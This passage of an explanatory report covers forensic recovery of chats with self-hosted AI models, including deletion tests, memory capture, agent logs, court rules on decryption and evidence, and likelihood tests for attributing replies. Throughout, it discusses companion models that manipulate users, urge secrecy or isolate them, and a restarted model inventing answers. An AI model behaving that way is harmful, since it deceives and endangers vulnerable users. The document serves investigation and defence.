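To test recovery, Jeong and colleagues created 100 chats in each of the five applications that store chats. They deleted 50 in each with the application's own delete function, then ran LangurTrace. They did the same with uploaded files where the application allowed uploads, and with five of ten downloaded models.

| Application | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered | Deleted models still identifiable |
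|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Not supported | 5 of 5 |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Not applicable |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | Not reported | 0 of 5 |
| Ollama | Does not store chats | Not applicable | 5 of 5 |

In total, 79 of the 250 deleted chats were recovered, or about 32%. This average is of little use for predicting a real case, because recovery depends mainly on which application the user chose, and no application's recovery rate was close to the average. Without Jan, the figure would be 29 of 200, or 14.5%.

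Jan did so well because it records the conversation twice, in its chat history and in the activity log of Cortex, the engine that runs its models. Jan sets this log to record a lot of detail, including the text of requests, the time and the model. Deleting a chat removes it from the history but not from the log.

The log could be even more useful than the test suggests. Each request repeats the earlier messages, so the last request in the log should contain the whole conversation except the final reply. However, the log looks like a debugging aid that the developers left switched on, and a later version of Jan could easily record less.

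The 29 of 50 Chatbox chats that were recovered came from backups. Chatbox copies its main file from time to time and later deletes the old copies, so a deleted chat is recoverable only while a backup containing it remains. Jeong and colleagues attribute the 21 unrecovered chats to the irregular timing of the backups. The conversations that matter most here last for months and will be in many more backups than a short test chat, so more than 58% of them may be recoverable if the police arrive soon after the deletion.

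Uploaded files sometimes outlast the conversation about them. In Msty, all 50 deleted uploads were still in an attachments folder, although none of the deleted chats were recovered. An investigator might therefore find a photograph or letter that the user showed the model, but not the model's comments on it. If the user had given the model transcripts of earlier conversations, as James did with ChatGPT, that folder would contain copies of them.

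After a user deletes a model, LM Studio still keeps the web address it was downloaded from and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. An investigator may be able to use these to download the identical model and test how it behaves.

The studies seem to disagree about deleted LM Studio chats. Jeong and colleagues recovered none, whereas Murtuza calls them "highly recoverable from unallocated space". Unallocated space is the part of a disk that the operating system has marked as free. Deleting a file usually removes its entry from the disk's index but leaves its contents in place until other data overwrites them. A technique called carving searches this space for recognisable fragments, which should be easy to find for LM Studio's conversation files because they have a regular structure.

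Jeong and colleagues did not try carving or examine memory or shadow copies, the snapshots of earlier file versions that Windows can keep. They point out that these methods may recover some of the data they count as lost. Their zero means that LangurTrace found no deleted chat in the files still on the disk. It doesn't cover the free space, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

But Murtuza did not measure the recovery of deleted chats either. His scripted session included deleting some of the files, but his results give no recovery rate for them, only the end of a broken-off sentence about a non-expert user trying to cover their tracks. His expectation is reasonable for a traditional hard disk. However, most newer computers have solid-state drives, which often clear freed space automatically soon after a deletion, and carving then finds nothing. A researcher could easily test this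 by deleting fifty chats on an ordinary laptop and trying to carve them after a day, a week and a month.

Murtuza reports that LM Studio may also keep requests sent to it by other programs, text extracted from documents that the user discussed with the model, and system prompts, including unfinished drafts. A draft could show somebody experimenting with a manipulative character. Much of this list relies on manuals, forum posts and bug reports, and was not checked in the ten-prompt test.

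Ibrahim and colleagues found another copy in a newer version of LM Studio. They put a unique random code into each prompt and later searched the program's files for it. With the default settings, LM Studio had written the prompts to a log as plain text, and prompts from earlier sessions were still there days later. If deleting a chat leaves this log untouched, as it does in Jan, repeating the deletion test on a recent LM Studio might no longer give zero. This is uncertain because the researchers did not delete any chats, and because the setting responsible belongs to LM Studio's built-in server, so the log may cover only requests from other programs.

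They found no prompts in Ollama's files, which fits Murtuza's results if their prompts reached Ollama from another program. They also watched the network during 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempt to contact an outside machine. So with a purely local set-up, the user's own devices and backups are the only places to look.

A determined user can reduce all of these traces. The recovery rates describe people who press delete and think no more about it.

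### Text left in memory

A running program keeps the text it is working on in the computer's memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Memory may be the only source for a conversation that was never written to disk, such as an interactive llama.cpp session.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much text stays in a llama.cpp server's memory. They sent the server prompts containing random codes, copied its memory after each reply finished, and counted the codes. They found 13 readable copies of the prompt in each of eight measurements and 14 in the ninth.

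The researchers then ran twelve sessions one after another, each standing for a different user, and copied the memory once at the end. Text from 11 of the 12 sessions was still there, in 110 copies that took up about 10.8 megabytes. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of sessions that leave text in memory is wide, from 65% to 98.5%. On a home computer, the twelve sessions would more likely be one person's last twelve conversations.

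The researchers followed the marked text through the program to find out where the copies came from. There are two stages:

1. The server makes many copies while it prepares a reply. It decodes the incoming request, puts the text into the layout that the model expects and gets it ready for processing, and these steps produce copies of their own. If the text outgrows the space set aside for it, the program moves it to a larger space and leaves the old version behind.
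2. When a step has finished with its copy, it releases that piece of memory for reuse. Releasing memory does not blank it. The text stays readable until the program happens to write something else in the same place.

No single mistake leaves the text in memory, so the problem is hard to fix. Even after the researchers changed the server to clean up some of the copies, text from 11 of the 12 sessions was recoverable. Text also stayed in main memory when part of the model's work was moved to a graphics card. After one request to a model running this way, nine marked copies remained, and they were still there after ten seconds of inactivity.

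The amount of conversation in each copy matters more to an investigator than the number of copies. A single surviving copy of a request sent late in a very long conversation could contain both sides of it. The experiment counted codes in test prompts, so it doesn't show whether a text that long would survive intact.

All of this helps only if someone captures the memory while the machine is running. After Ibrahim and colleagues stopped the server, they found no codes in the memory belonging to that program, which was the only memory they examined. They note that the text may have remained elsewhere in physical memory.

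A study of a hosted service suggests that a conversation can sometimes stay in memory after the chat program closes. Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, had ChatGPT write an email from an invented bank and then captured the computer's entire memory. They removed the application and, without restarting the computer, captured the memory again. Both captures contained the text of the email. This was one test of a different program, but it is a good reason to capture the whole machine's memory even if the runner has already closed.

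Switching the computer off would destroy most of this evidence. Murtuza notes that the operating system can move some of the contents of memory to a file on the disk, where fragments may survive. Unless they do, an officer who unplugs a suspect's running computer may lose the only copy of the conversation.

Memory is also a poor source for the early part of a user's relationship with the model. It holds only what programs have handled since the machine last started, and newer text gradually overwrites older text. If the user opened a new chat every week, memory might show how the relationship ended but not how the model gained the user's trust.

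### Phones

People can also run small models on a phone. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues tested ten Android apps that do this. One of them, Iris, saved no chats to the phone's storage, so an investigator who copied only the storage would find the model but no conversation.

Researchers tested ORISA, a system that recovers chat text from an app's memory, in 60 sessions on a Google Pixel 6 with three small models. In each session, they told the model invented project notes until the conversation passed 1,000 tokens, deleted the chat in the app, and captured the app's memory. ORISA recovered all the text still within the model's context window, plus an average of 233 tokens of older text that the model could no longer use. That was about 38% of the older text according to the paper's results table, although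 the abstract gives 33%.

These are good results for very short conversations. The researchers set the context window to 256 or 512 tokens, and the average session yielded roughly 620 tokens, or perhaps 450 English words. A real user would probably set a larger window, and more text might then survive, but we can't tell from these 60 sessions how much of a months-long conversation could be recovered.

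ORISA can also restart the deleted conversation. It recovers the text and the model's stored calculations about it, then loads both into a fresh copy of the model, which an investigator can then question. When asked to list the project notes, restarted sessions listed 46 on average. The paper reports this as 169.6% because it counts only the 27 notes that were still in the original context window. But the researchers had given each session an average of 94 notes, so the restarted sessions listed about half.

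Xu and colleagues argue that investigators can treat the answers from restarted sessions as credible evidence. In a separate test with 450 questions, the restarted sessions gave exactly as many right and wrong answers as the originals. This shows that restarting a session does little or no damage, but the original models' answers were not very reliable. Of the 450 questions, 150 asked about things that nobody had told the model, and it made up answers to 26 of them (17%). One model, when asked for a client's passphrase that had never come up, answered "DEBUG-ON-2025". An investigator who asked a restarted companion whether it had encouraged a crime could get an equally confident made-up answer, so the recovered text is much better evidence than anything the model says about it afterwards.

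The most relevant app in the study is ChatterUI, which lets users create characters to talk to. The researchers set up a character, chatted with it and deleted the conversation. The character's description was still in memory, because the app keeps it permanently in the model's prompt. In a cultivation case, such a description could show whether somebody had asked for a possessive or manipulative companion.

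The method works only if the app is still running when the police take the phone, and Android may close background apps to free memory. The investigator also needs a way to copy the memory. Xu and colleagues used a phone they already had full administrative control over, though they expect police to have other means. *LEMON* describes one possible tool, which captures memory from recent Android phones without advance preparation. Its developers demonstrated it on two phones.

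ChatterUI is also the closest program in these studies to SillyTavern, a popular interface for role-play with invented characters on a home computer, which none of them tested. Jeong and colleagues expect programs of the same kind to leave the same kinds of traces, so any SillyTavern chats the user has not deleted should be readable. The five applications in their deletion test differed too much to predict what would happen to deleted chats.

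### Self-hosted agents

A study of OpenClaw suggests that self-hosted agents leave much better records than ordinary chat programs. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed it on a Linux machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies.

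OpenClaw writes a transcript of each session, including the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool the agent used. When the user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds "deleted" and the time of deletion to the transcript's filename, but leaves the contents on the disk.

Separate files describe the agent's personality, what it has learned about the user and what it should remember from day to day. The agent can edit these files, and the transcript records its edits, so an investigator can often reconstruct earlier versions. If the file about the user says she resents her manager and has nobody to talk to, the transcript may show when the agent added this and which conversation it came from. The transcript doesn't record changes the user makes by hand.

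Gruber and Hilgert also found records of scheduled tasks, which the agent carries out without a new message from the user. These records would help investigators establish who kept the relationship going, for example whether a companion wrote to a lonely user every evening or only answered the user's messages.

The transcript can include the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Gruber and Hilgert used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted Google model that supplied only summaries of its reasoning. OpenClaw saves whatever the model sends, so a local model that outputs its full reasoning could leave all of it on the disk. With some models, OpenClaw hides the reasoning from the user. An investigator should therefore separate the text that the user saw, which could have influenced them, from the text that OpenClaw hid.

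The test used a hosted model, so Google could also have had a record. But the agent software writes the files on the user's machine, and it should write most of the same ones with a local model. With either kind of model, OpenClaw deletes its activity logs once they are more than 24 hours old, usually the next time it starts.

Memory may also help when an agent's logs are missing. In *With or Without Logs*, Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches memory for messages between an agent and its tools. Many agents send these messages in a standard format, the Model Context Protocol, which makes them easy to recognise, and each request has a number that matches it to its answer. The program recovered which tools the agents had used, the requests they had sent and the answers they had received. This could show that an agent had looked something up or changed a file, but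 it would not recover the conversation that led to that action.

### Traces of fine-tuning

None of these experiments looked at what fine-tuning leaves behind, which Murtuza names as a subject for future work. This matters because the training examples may be the user's old conversations, as they were in the Luca guide. Deleting a chat in Jan or LM Studio would not delete the exported chats or the training set made from them, because both are separate from the program in which the user now chats.

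The export is better evidence than the training set, because people choose what goes into a training set. Someone who wants a warm companion may leave out the conversations in which the old model refused, disagreed or told them to see a doctor. A reader who saw only the training set would then overestimate how much the old model had flattered the user. Comparing the two files would show what the user removed, which could be informative.

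Fine-tuning also produces new weights. To save memory, home users often train an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works with the original model. An adapter contains numbers and no readable conversation. The file's date suggests when the training took place, and the settings saved with it usually include the original model's name. The training program may also leave logs and unfinished versions of the adapter. If the user rented a machine to do the training, some of these files may be on that machine instead.

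Hashes can help show whether someone has changed a model. Ollama names each part of a model by its hash, and Jeong and colleagues suggest comparing these hashes with public collections of models. If the weights match a public download, the user did not alter that file. If they match nothing, somebody may have fine-tuned the model at home, but the user may just have compressed it differently, or the uploader may have removed the public copy.

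If the training set is gone, the fine-tuned model may still be able to reproduce parts of it, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. An investigator could give the model the opening of a likely conversation and see how it continues. This method has the same problem as the restarted sessions on phones, because a made-up passage can look just like a memorised one. A passage would be much stronger evidence if it matched an independent copy, such as a screenshot the user sent to a friend.

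## What recovered files can prove in an investigation

The researchers who recovered deleted chats already had access to the machines. Police need the device, legal authority to search it and a way past its password or encryption. A court will then want to know whether the transcript is genuine and, after that, what produced the model's replies and whether those replies affected the user.

### Getting into the device

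With a hosted service, the company holds its own copy of the chat logs, so investigators can demand them by subpoena or warrant without the user's cooperation or password. Malkin notes that the legal privilege protecting conversations with a lawyer or therapist does not cover these logs.

A self-hosting user may be the only person who can unlock the record of a conversation. Someone who feels wronged by a model will probably give investigators the password, as James gave his logs to CNN. Access is harder to get when a suspect refuses to give the password or the user has died.

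The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be forced to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and courts disagree about whether unlocking a device counts as testifying. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* describes a case that resembles a search for self-hosted chats. A man refused to decrypt his laptop and five external hard drives for a grand jury, and a judge held him in contempt. Prosecutors had promised not to use the act of decryption against him, but they still wanted to use what they found on the drives. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this promise didn't protect him enough and that he could keep the drives locked.

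State courts have split over phone passcodes. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the high courts of Utah, Indiana and Pennsylvania have sided with suspects, while those of New Jersey, Massachusetts and Illinois have sided with the police. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, explains that New Jersey's court relied on the "foregone conclusion" doctrine, which lets the state demand a password if it can show that the suspect knows it. Federal appeals courts have split over fingerprints. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit compared a forced fingerprint unlock to a blood test, which the Fifth Amendment does not prevent. In January 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that unlocking a phone this way counts as testimony because it reveals what the owner knows and controls.

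The United Kingdom has a clearer rule. Under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, the authorities can serve a notice requiring someone to make encrypted data readable, and knowingly refusing is a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. If prosecutors show that the person once had the key, the court presumes that they still have it. A person who claims to have forgotten it must produce some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Before serving a notice, the police must get written advice from a national technical centre, according to IPCO, the office that oversees these powers.

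British authorities can therefore punish a suspect for refusing to unlock a disk, but they can't unlock it themselves. A suspect whose chats would prove a murder may choose two years in prison over unlocking the disk, while a provider has no such reason to resist.

Punishing people who refuse to give police their passwords also appears compatible with European human rights law. In *Minteh v. France* (May 2026), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the conviction of a man who would not give police his phone passwords. The court reasoned that the data existed whether or not he cooperated. Javier Escobar Veas objects in *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that knowing a password is itself evidence of control over a device. Self-hosted chats have no account or payment details attached, so on a shared family computer, knowing the password might be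 the best evidence of who was typing.

A user can also destroy the only copy during the search. US prosecutors charged Samuel Tunick after he apparently gave border agents a code that erased his phone, according to Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026). The case was still pending in July 2026, and a conviction would not restore the data.

Even when a device is unlocked, investigators may read only what their warrant covers. To investigate cultivation, they need to read months of intimate conversation, most of it irrelevant to any crime. A warrant limited to the week of the offence would exclude the earlier messages they need most.

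### Whether the transcript is genuine

Many local interfaces store conversations as ordinary text, which the user can edit. A defendant could insert a reply that encourages the crime or delete replies that discourage it. If the chat were on ChatGPT, OpenAI's copy might expose the change. A self-hosted chat has no independent copy unless there is a backup or screenshot.

Forensic examiners calculate a file's hash when they copy it. If a later hash matches, nobody has altered the file since then, but the user could have altered it before the examiners copied it.

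Other traces on the same machine can help show whether a transcript is genuine. Murtuza found that LM Studio names each conversation file after the time it was created, to the millisecond, and an examiner can compare that time with the program's logs. If the transcript shows a long conversation on a night when the logs show no requests to the runner, at least one of them is wrong. A forger would have to change every trace consistently, which is possible but laborious.

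Murtuza suggests that developers make logs harder to alter by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry would then break the chain, but a user who controls the machine could recalculate the whole chain after an edit. The scheme would work much better if the program regularly sent the latest hash to someone else, who could store it without seeing the conversation.

American courts can admit a document without being certain that it is genuine. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* explains. An examiner who can say where they found the transcript, and that the logs match it, would probably meet that standard. The jury could still decide that the user had doctored it.

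### What US courts require of experts

An expert who interprets the files faces a stricter test, known as Daubert after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Judges ask whether the method is testable, peer reviewed and accepted by specialists, and whether it has a known error rate. Rule 702 also requires the expert to have sufficient facts or data and to apply the method reliably to the case. Reading an undeleted LM Studio file should pass easily, because another examiner can open the same file. An expert who testified that a transcript shows cultivation would struggle, because nobody has measured how often such judgements are wrong.

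Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Such evidence now often has to meet only the rules on relevance and authentication, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

The proposal has stalled and is not in force. The judiciary's evidence committee published it for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it. In June, the parent committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

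This delay probably matters little for the transcripts themselves. Rule 707 would cover machine output that amounts to expert opinion, such as an AI's medical diagnosis. When a companion tells its user to keep a secret, the prosecution offers the message as evidence that it was sent, not as an opinion for the jury to accept. The rule could matter if a party used software to identify which model wrote a message and called no expert to explain the result.

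### Running the model again

When a model is self-hosted, investigators can't get a copy of the conversation from a provider, but they may be able to recover the model itself. Outsiders can no longer test a hosted model once the company retires it, whereas a home user's disk may still hold the exact weights, which an investigator can copy and run as often as necessary.

The weights are not enough, however. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on making model outputs reproducible, treats a reply as the result of five things: the model, the type of hardware, the prompt, the random seed and the decoding settings. The prompt is everything the model received, including the system prompt and the earlier conversation. The decoding settings control how the program picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. One setting, temperature, controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The seed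 is the number that starts the random choices, so the same seed produces the same sequence.

Much of this may be on the disk. Hashes can identify the weights, and Murtuza found that LM Studio's saved presets can include the system prompt and the temperature. The header of a typical weights file lists the model's design, degree of compression and maximum context length. The seed is more likely to be missing, because a program can pick a new one for each reply without recording it.

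Even with all five, the new reply may differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. This can change one token, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs. On a busy server, the order of the arithmetic depends partly on how many other requests are running. A home computer with one user should vary less, but using a different graphics card in the investigation would reintroduce some variation.

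Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates these small differences, for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises. The checker gives the model the original text, uses the original seed and works out which token the program should have picked at each position. When the set-up is right, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the check could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version of itself compressed to four bits per weight. If the seed survives on a suspect's computer, a similar match would be excellent evidence that this model produced the reply.

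### The likelihood test

Without the seed, an investigator can still ask how likely each candidate model was to write the reply. Let x be everything the model received and y the logged reply, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The score of the reply under one model is:

score = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, given everything before it. The procedure has four steps:

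1. Choose the candidates, for example the original download and the fine-tuned version on the user's disk.
2. Give each candidate the context and the logged reply. The model doesn't write anything new, so this takes one quick pass and needs no seed.
3. Read off the probability of every token in the reply, adjusted for the temperature and other decoding settings, and add up the logarithms.
4. Subtract one total from the other.

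In an invented example, a 200-token reply has an average natural-log probability of -0.9 per token under the fine-tuned model and -1.6 under the original. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 41% and 20% per token, so each token is typically about twice as likely under the fine-tuned model. Over the whole reply, the log probabilities total -180 and -320, a difference of 140. The reply is therefore e¹⁴⁰ times as likely under the fine-tuned model, which is roughly a 6 followed by 60 zeros.

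Telling a jury that these are the odds that the fine-tuned model wrote the reply would be a serious mistake, because the calculation covers only two possible authors, the fine-tuned model and the original. It leaves out everyone else, including the user. Somebody who has talked to a companion for years can probably imitate its voice well. A forged reply full of the companion's pet names could score far higher under the fine-tuned model than under the original, even though neither wrote it.

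An investigator should therefore also check whether the reply looks normal for the favoured model. They could have the model answer many similar messages and score its answers the same way. If its real answers almost always average between -0.8 and -1.0, an average of -0.9 is unremarkable, while a forgery averaging -2.5 would stand out. Repeating the test on replies from known sources, including human forgeries, would give the error rate that courts consider under Daubert.

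Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios to link traces to their sources. The program of ICFIS's *12th International Conference on Forensic Inference and Statistics* (2026) includes a talk on matching wire cuts to a blade and a session on validation studies and error rates. But chat transcripts need their own validation. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, but introduced only technical faults, such as compression, a wrong temperature or a wrong seed. Their results don't give an error rate for distinguishing a manipulative fine-tune's output from the original model's or a forger's.

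### How the test can go wrong

A short reply is weak evidence of which model wrote it. At the rate in the invented example, a five-token reply such as "Don't tell your sister" would give a difference of 3.5, or a ratio of about 33, and hundreds of other models might have written the same words. The most damaging line in a transcript may therefore be the hardest to attribute. Scoring the whole conversation gives a much bigger number, but one inserted line would hardly change it. An investigator should therefore also score each reply separately.

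Genuine output can also mislead. Most chat interfaces let the user regenerate a reply, so a defendant could generate fifty versions, keep the one that encourages the crime and delete the rest. The test would correctly attribute that reply to the model, but the jury would get a false idea of how the model usually behaved. A server log showing fifty requests in ten minutes might reveal this.

The context can be uncertain as well. If the system prompt is missing, every score is based on the wrong context x. An investigator can try likely system prompts, but after enough tries will find one that makes almost any reply look natural. A fairer method is to choose the prompt using half of the conversation and test it on the other half. In a long chat, the model may also have received only the most recent part. LM Studio can display the exact text that goes into the model, but Murtuza found that it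 doesn't save this display unless the user redirects it to a file.

Wrong settings can hide a real difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that a simple version of the likelihood test, which scores text under the expected model alone, needed about five to ten times as many tokens as the seed-based check to detect some faults, including compression. When they adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average score matched the original's, the simple test did little better than chance. Comparing two specific candidates is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model that generated the text will on average score at least as high as the other, provided the context and settings are right.

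Rounding differences matter mainly when the candidates are nearly identical. For one of their three models, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to different software changed the results about as much as one form of compression did. This could make it hard to tell two compressed copies of a model apart, but a fine-tune that changed the model's personality should change the results much more. Running the test with the suspect's software version and a similar graphics card would reduce the problem.

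### Four separate questions

Investigators who prove that a model wrote a reply still need separate evidence for why it did so, whether it treats other people the same way, and whether the reply had any effect.

| Question | Evidence from the case | What rerunning the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model write this? | A transcript that agrees with logs, backups and memory | A seed-based match or a likelihood score |
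| Was it instructed or fine-tuned to write it? | System prompt, hashes, training files and their dates | Replies with and without the prompt, from the original and modified weights |
| Does it do the same to other users? | Other users' conversations | Its behaviour towards simulated users |
| Did it change what this user did? | The user's earlier plans, messages, purchases and witnesses | Almost nothing |

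To find out whether the system prompt or fine-tuning caused the manipulation, an investigator can test the original and modified weights, each with and without the system prompt. Suppose each combination answers the same message 100 times. If, for both sets of weights, about 60 replies urge secrecy with the system prompt and about 4 do without it, the prompt is the likely cause. If only replies from the modified weights urge secrecy, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

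If all four combinations produce replies that urge secrecy, the cause may be the developer's training or the conversation itself. A model tends to continue in the style of the earlier replies in its context, so an ordinary model given three months of manipulative replies it didn't write may continue the manipulation. The investigator should repeat the test from points in the chat before the manipulative replies began.

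None of this identifies who wrote the instructions, but Murtuza found that LM Studio keeps user-made presets in a different folder from those downloaded from other people, which is a useful clue. An Ollama model can also come with a system prompt written by its uploader, so a user might never have read the instructions that shaped their companion.

Testing how a model treats other users is easier in one respect, because investigators can simulate as many as they like. They could run the same weights with a simulated lonely student, a happily married engineer and an angry employee, and see whom the model tries to isolate. If the hash matches a public download, other people may be running the same file. These tests show what the model can be expected to do in similar conversations, but investigators need real users' logs to learn what it has actually done to people. The tests could also miss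 bad behavior that appears only in rare circumstances that no simulated user creates. Developers face the same problem when they search weights for hidden aims before release.

Replaying the conversation can't show whether the model changed what the user did. An investigator would need to run the same months again with a harmless model and see whether the person still committed the act, which is impossible. Even the conversation can't be replayed properly from the start, because the user's later messages responded to the original model's replies and would no longer fit if those replies changed. Another model could play the user, but its choices would be evidence about that model rather than the user.

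Investigators gather the remaining evidence through ordinary detective work, using the transcript as a timeline. It matters who first raised the idea, whether the user resisted it, and whether the user acted soon after a particular reply. In James's case, a log in which ChatGPT recommended computer parts, followed by a receipt for those parts, would be strong evidence that it influenced what he bought, but weaker evidence that he would never have built anything without it. Evidence from before the user started talking to the model matters just as much. If a suspect had already bought the weapon and written out the plan, the model is very unlikely to have given them the idea, though it might still have persuaded them to go ahead when they had doubts.

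## What people around the user can notice: studies of attackers and insiders

When no company keeps the conversation, the first warning usually comes from the user's behaviour. A wife may notice that her husband has dropped his friends and is certain of a strange new belief. A colleague may see him opening files he has no reason to read. He may buy something odd, turn up at the home of someone he resents, or tell a friend what he plans to do. There seem to be no studies of how often people influenced by self-hosted models show these signs, so the closest evidence comes from research on terrorists, mass shooters and spies.

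### How often somebody knew

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone, and found that the attacks were rarely sudden and that other people generally knew something beforehand. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) reports that in 79% of cases others knew about the person's extremist ideology, in 64% family and friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58% somebody knew details of the preparations.

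When would-be attackers reveal their motives or plans, intentionally or not, researchers call it leakage. Later studies have measured it in different groups. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, uses British police files, which should be more complete than newspaper reports. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, studied lone actors in Europe. The FBI reviewed 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015, and WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) lists its main findings. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* covers 170 American shooters, most of whom were not terrorists.

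| Study | People studied | Share who gave others some warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, first study | 119 lone-actor terrorists | 64% (family and friends knew of the intent) |
| Gill and colleagues, police files | 49 lone-actor terrorists in the UK, 1995–2015 | 63.3% (a bystander saw some of the preparation) |
| RUSI | Lone-actor terrorists in Europe | 46% (any leakage) |
| *Communication of Intent* | 170 mass public shooters in the US, 1966–2019 | 46.5% (told someone they meant to do harm) |
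| FBI, as summarised by WaterISAC | 52 lone attackers in the US | 25% (someone knew of the research, planning or preparation) |

The FBI's 25% is much lower than the 58% in the first study, although both concern knowledge of preparations. One likely reason is that the first study included people who only planned an attack. If a friend's tip led the police to stop a plot, the plotter could appear in that sample but not among the FBI's attackers. The two studies may also have used different standards for how much a person had to know.

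Far more people were worried about an offender's behaviour than knew about a plan. According to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*, bystanders had expressed concern about the offender's behaviour in all of the FBI's cases. UPI (2019) reports that more than half of the people in a position to notice had tried to intervene or voice their concerns. Both can be true if the first figure is a share of cases and the second is a share of people.

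Attackers tell different people different things. Rose and Morrison read the court records of 31 Americans inspired by Islamic State and found that these people mostly expressed support for the cause in writing, online and to the public. They more often revealed their intentions and plans in speech, to people they took for fellow sympathisers. Family members may hear much less. Of the 79 mass shooters who had revealed an intention to do harm, only 6 had told an immediate family member other than a spouse.

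### What the studies of spies add

The US Defense Department's personnel security researchers have kept a database of American spies since the 1980s. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used published sources to describe 209 people who committed espionage-related offences. Her main findings concern the spies' backgrounds, methods and motives rather than what friends and colleagues knew, so they can't confirm the figures for terrorists. They do help show how much evidence is lost when there is no human recruiter.

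Of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited six in ten of the recruits, or about 24% of the whole group (roughly 16 people), and family or friends recruited the rest. The spies whom no foreign service recruited had no secret meetings with a recruiter at the start for colleagues to notice, although many of them would have met someone later.

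Most of the recent group (68%) also received no payment. That figure needs some care because a quarter of the group never managed to pass on any information, and the database includes people who leaked secrets or broke export laws as well as traditional spies. Still, if a model influenced an employee to steal documents, the lack of unexplained money would not make the case very unusual.

The spy would still need someone to give the documents to. Volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy. A chat model can encourage an employee to do this, but it can't receive the documents in the embassy's place, and the employee's visit, call or email may attract attention.

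### Noticing is not the same as reporting

Seldon's *Top 5 Tips From the FBI* describes an official review of 150 cases of Sunni violent extremism. In 75% of them, at least one bystander noticed warning signs, but in more than half of those cases the bystanders took no action. Somebody both noticed and acted in fewer than 38% of all cases. Relatives and peers made up four-fifths of the bystanders. Strangers made up only 5%, but they were the most likely to report what they saw.

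NCTC, DHS and FBI's *Enhancing Bystander Reporting To Prevent Terrorism* (2024), a guide for American police and other first responders, says people may keep quiet about someone they love because of fears such as sending a relative to prison for a long time or slandering an innocent person. CNA's *Empowering Bystanders To Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) finds that people close to a potential attacker generally prefer to speak confidentially to a person, and want to hear what came of their report.

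Reporting can also fail. The young man who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, had a history of violence. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, people had referred him to government prevention programmes three times before the attack.

The family of someone attached to a self-hosted companion may have no crime to report and no company that could suspend the account. They can talk to the user or a doctor, or try to take away the computer, but taking it away could easily make the user trust them less.

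### Why a common sign can still be a poor test

Most of these studies look back at known offenders. They can therefore estimate what proportion of offenders showed a warning sign, but not what proportion of people who show that sign go on to offend, which can be very different.

In a hypothetical population of a million people that includes 10 future offenders, a sign such as a sudden fixation on a grievance might appear in 6 of the 10 and in 1% of everyone else. About 10,000 people who are not future offenders would then show the sign. Investigating everyone with the sign would find 6 offenders among roughly 10,006 people, or one in 1,668, and would miss the other four.

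The same calculation in symbols is:

P(offender | sign) = (0.6 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0006

The sign is 60 times as common among offenders as among other people, which would be an impressive result in a study of offenders, but offenders are so rare that it is still a poor way to search a population for them.

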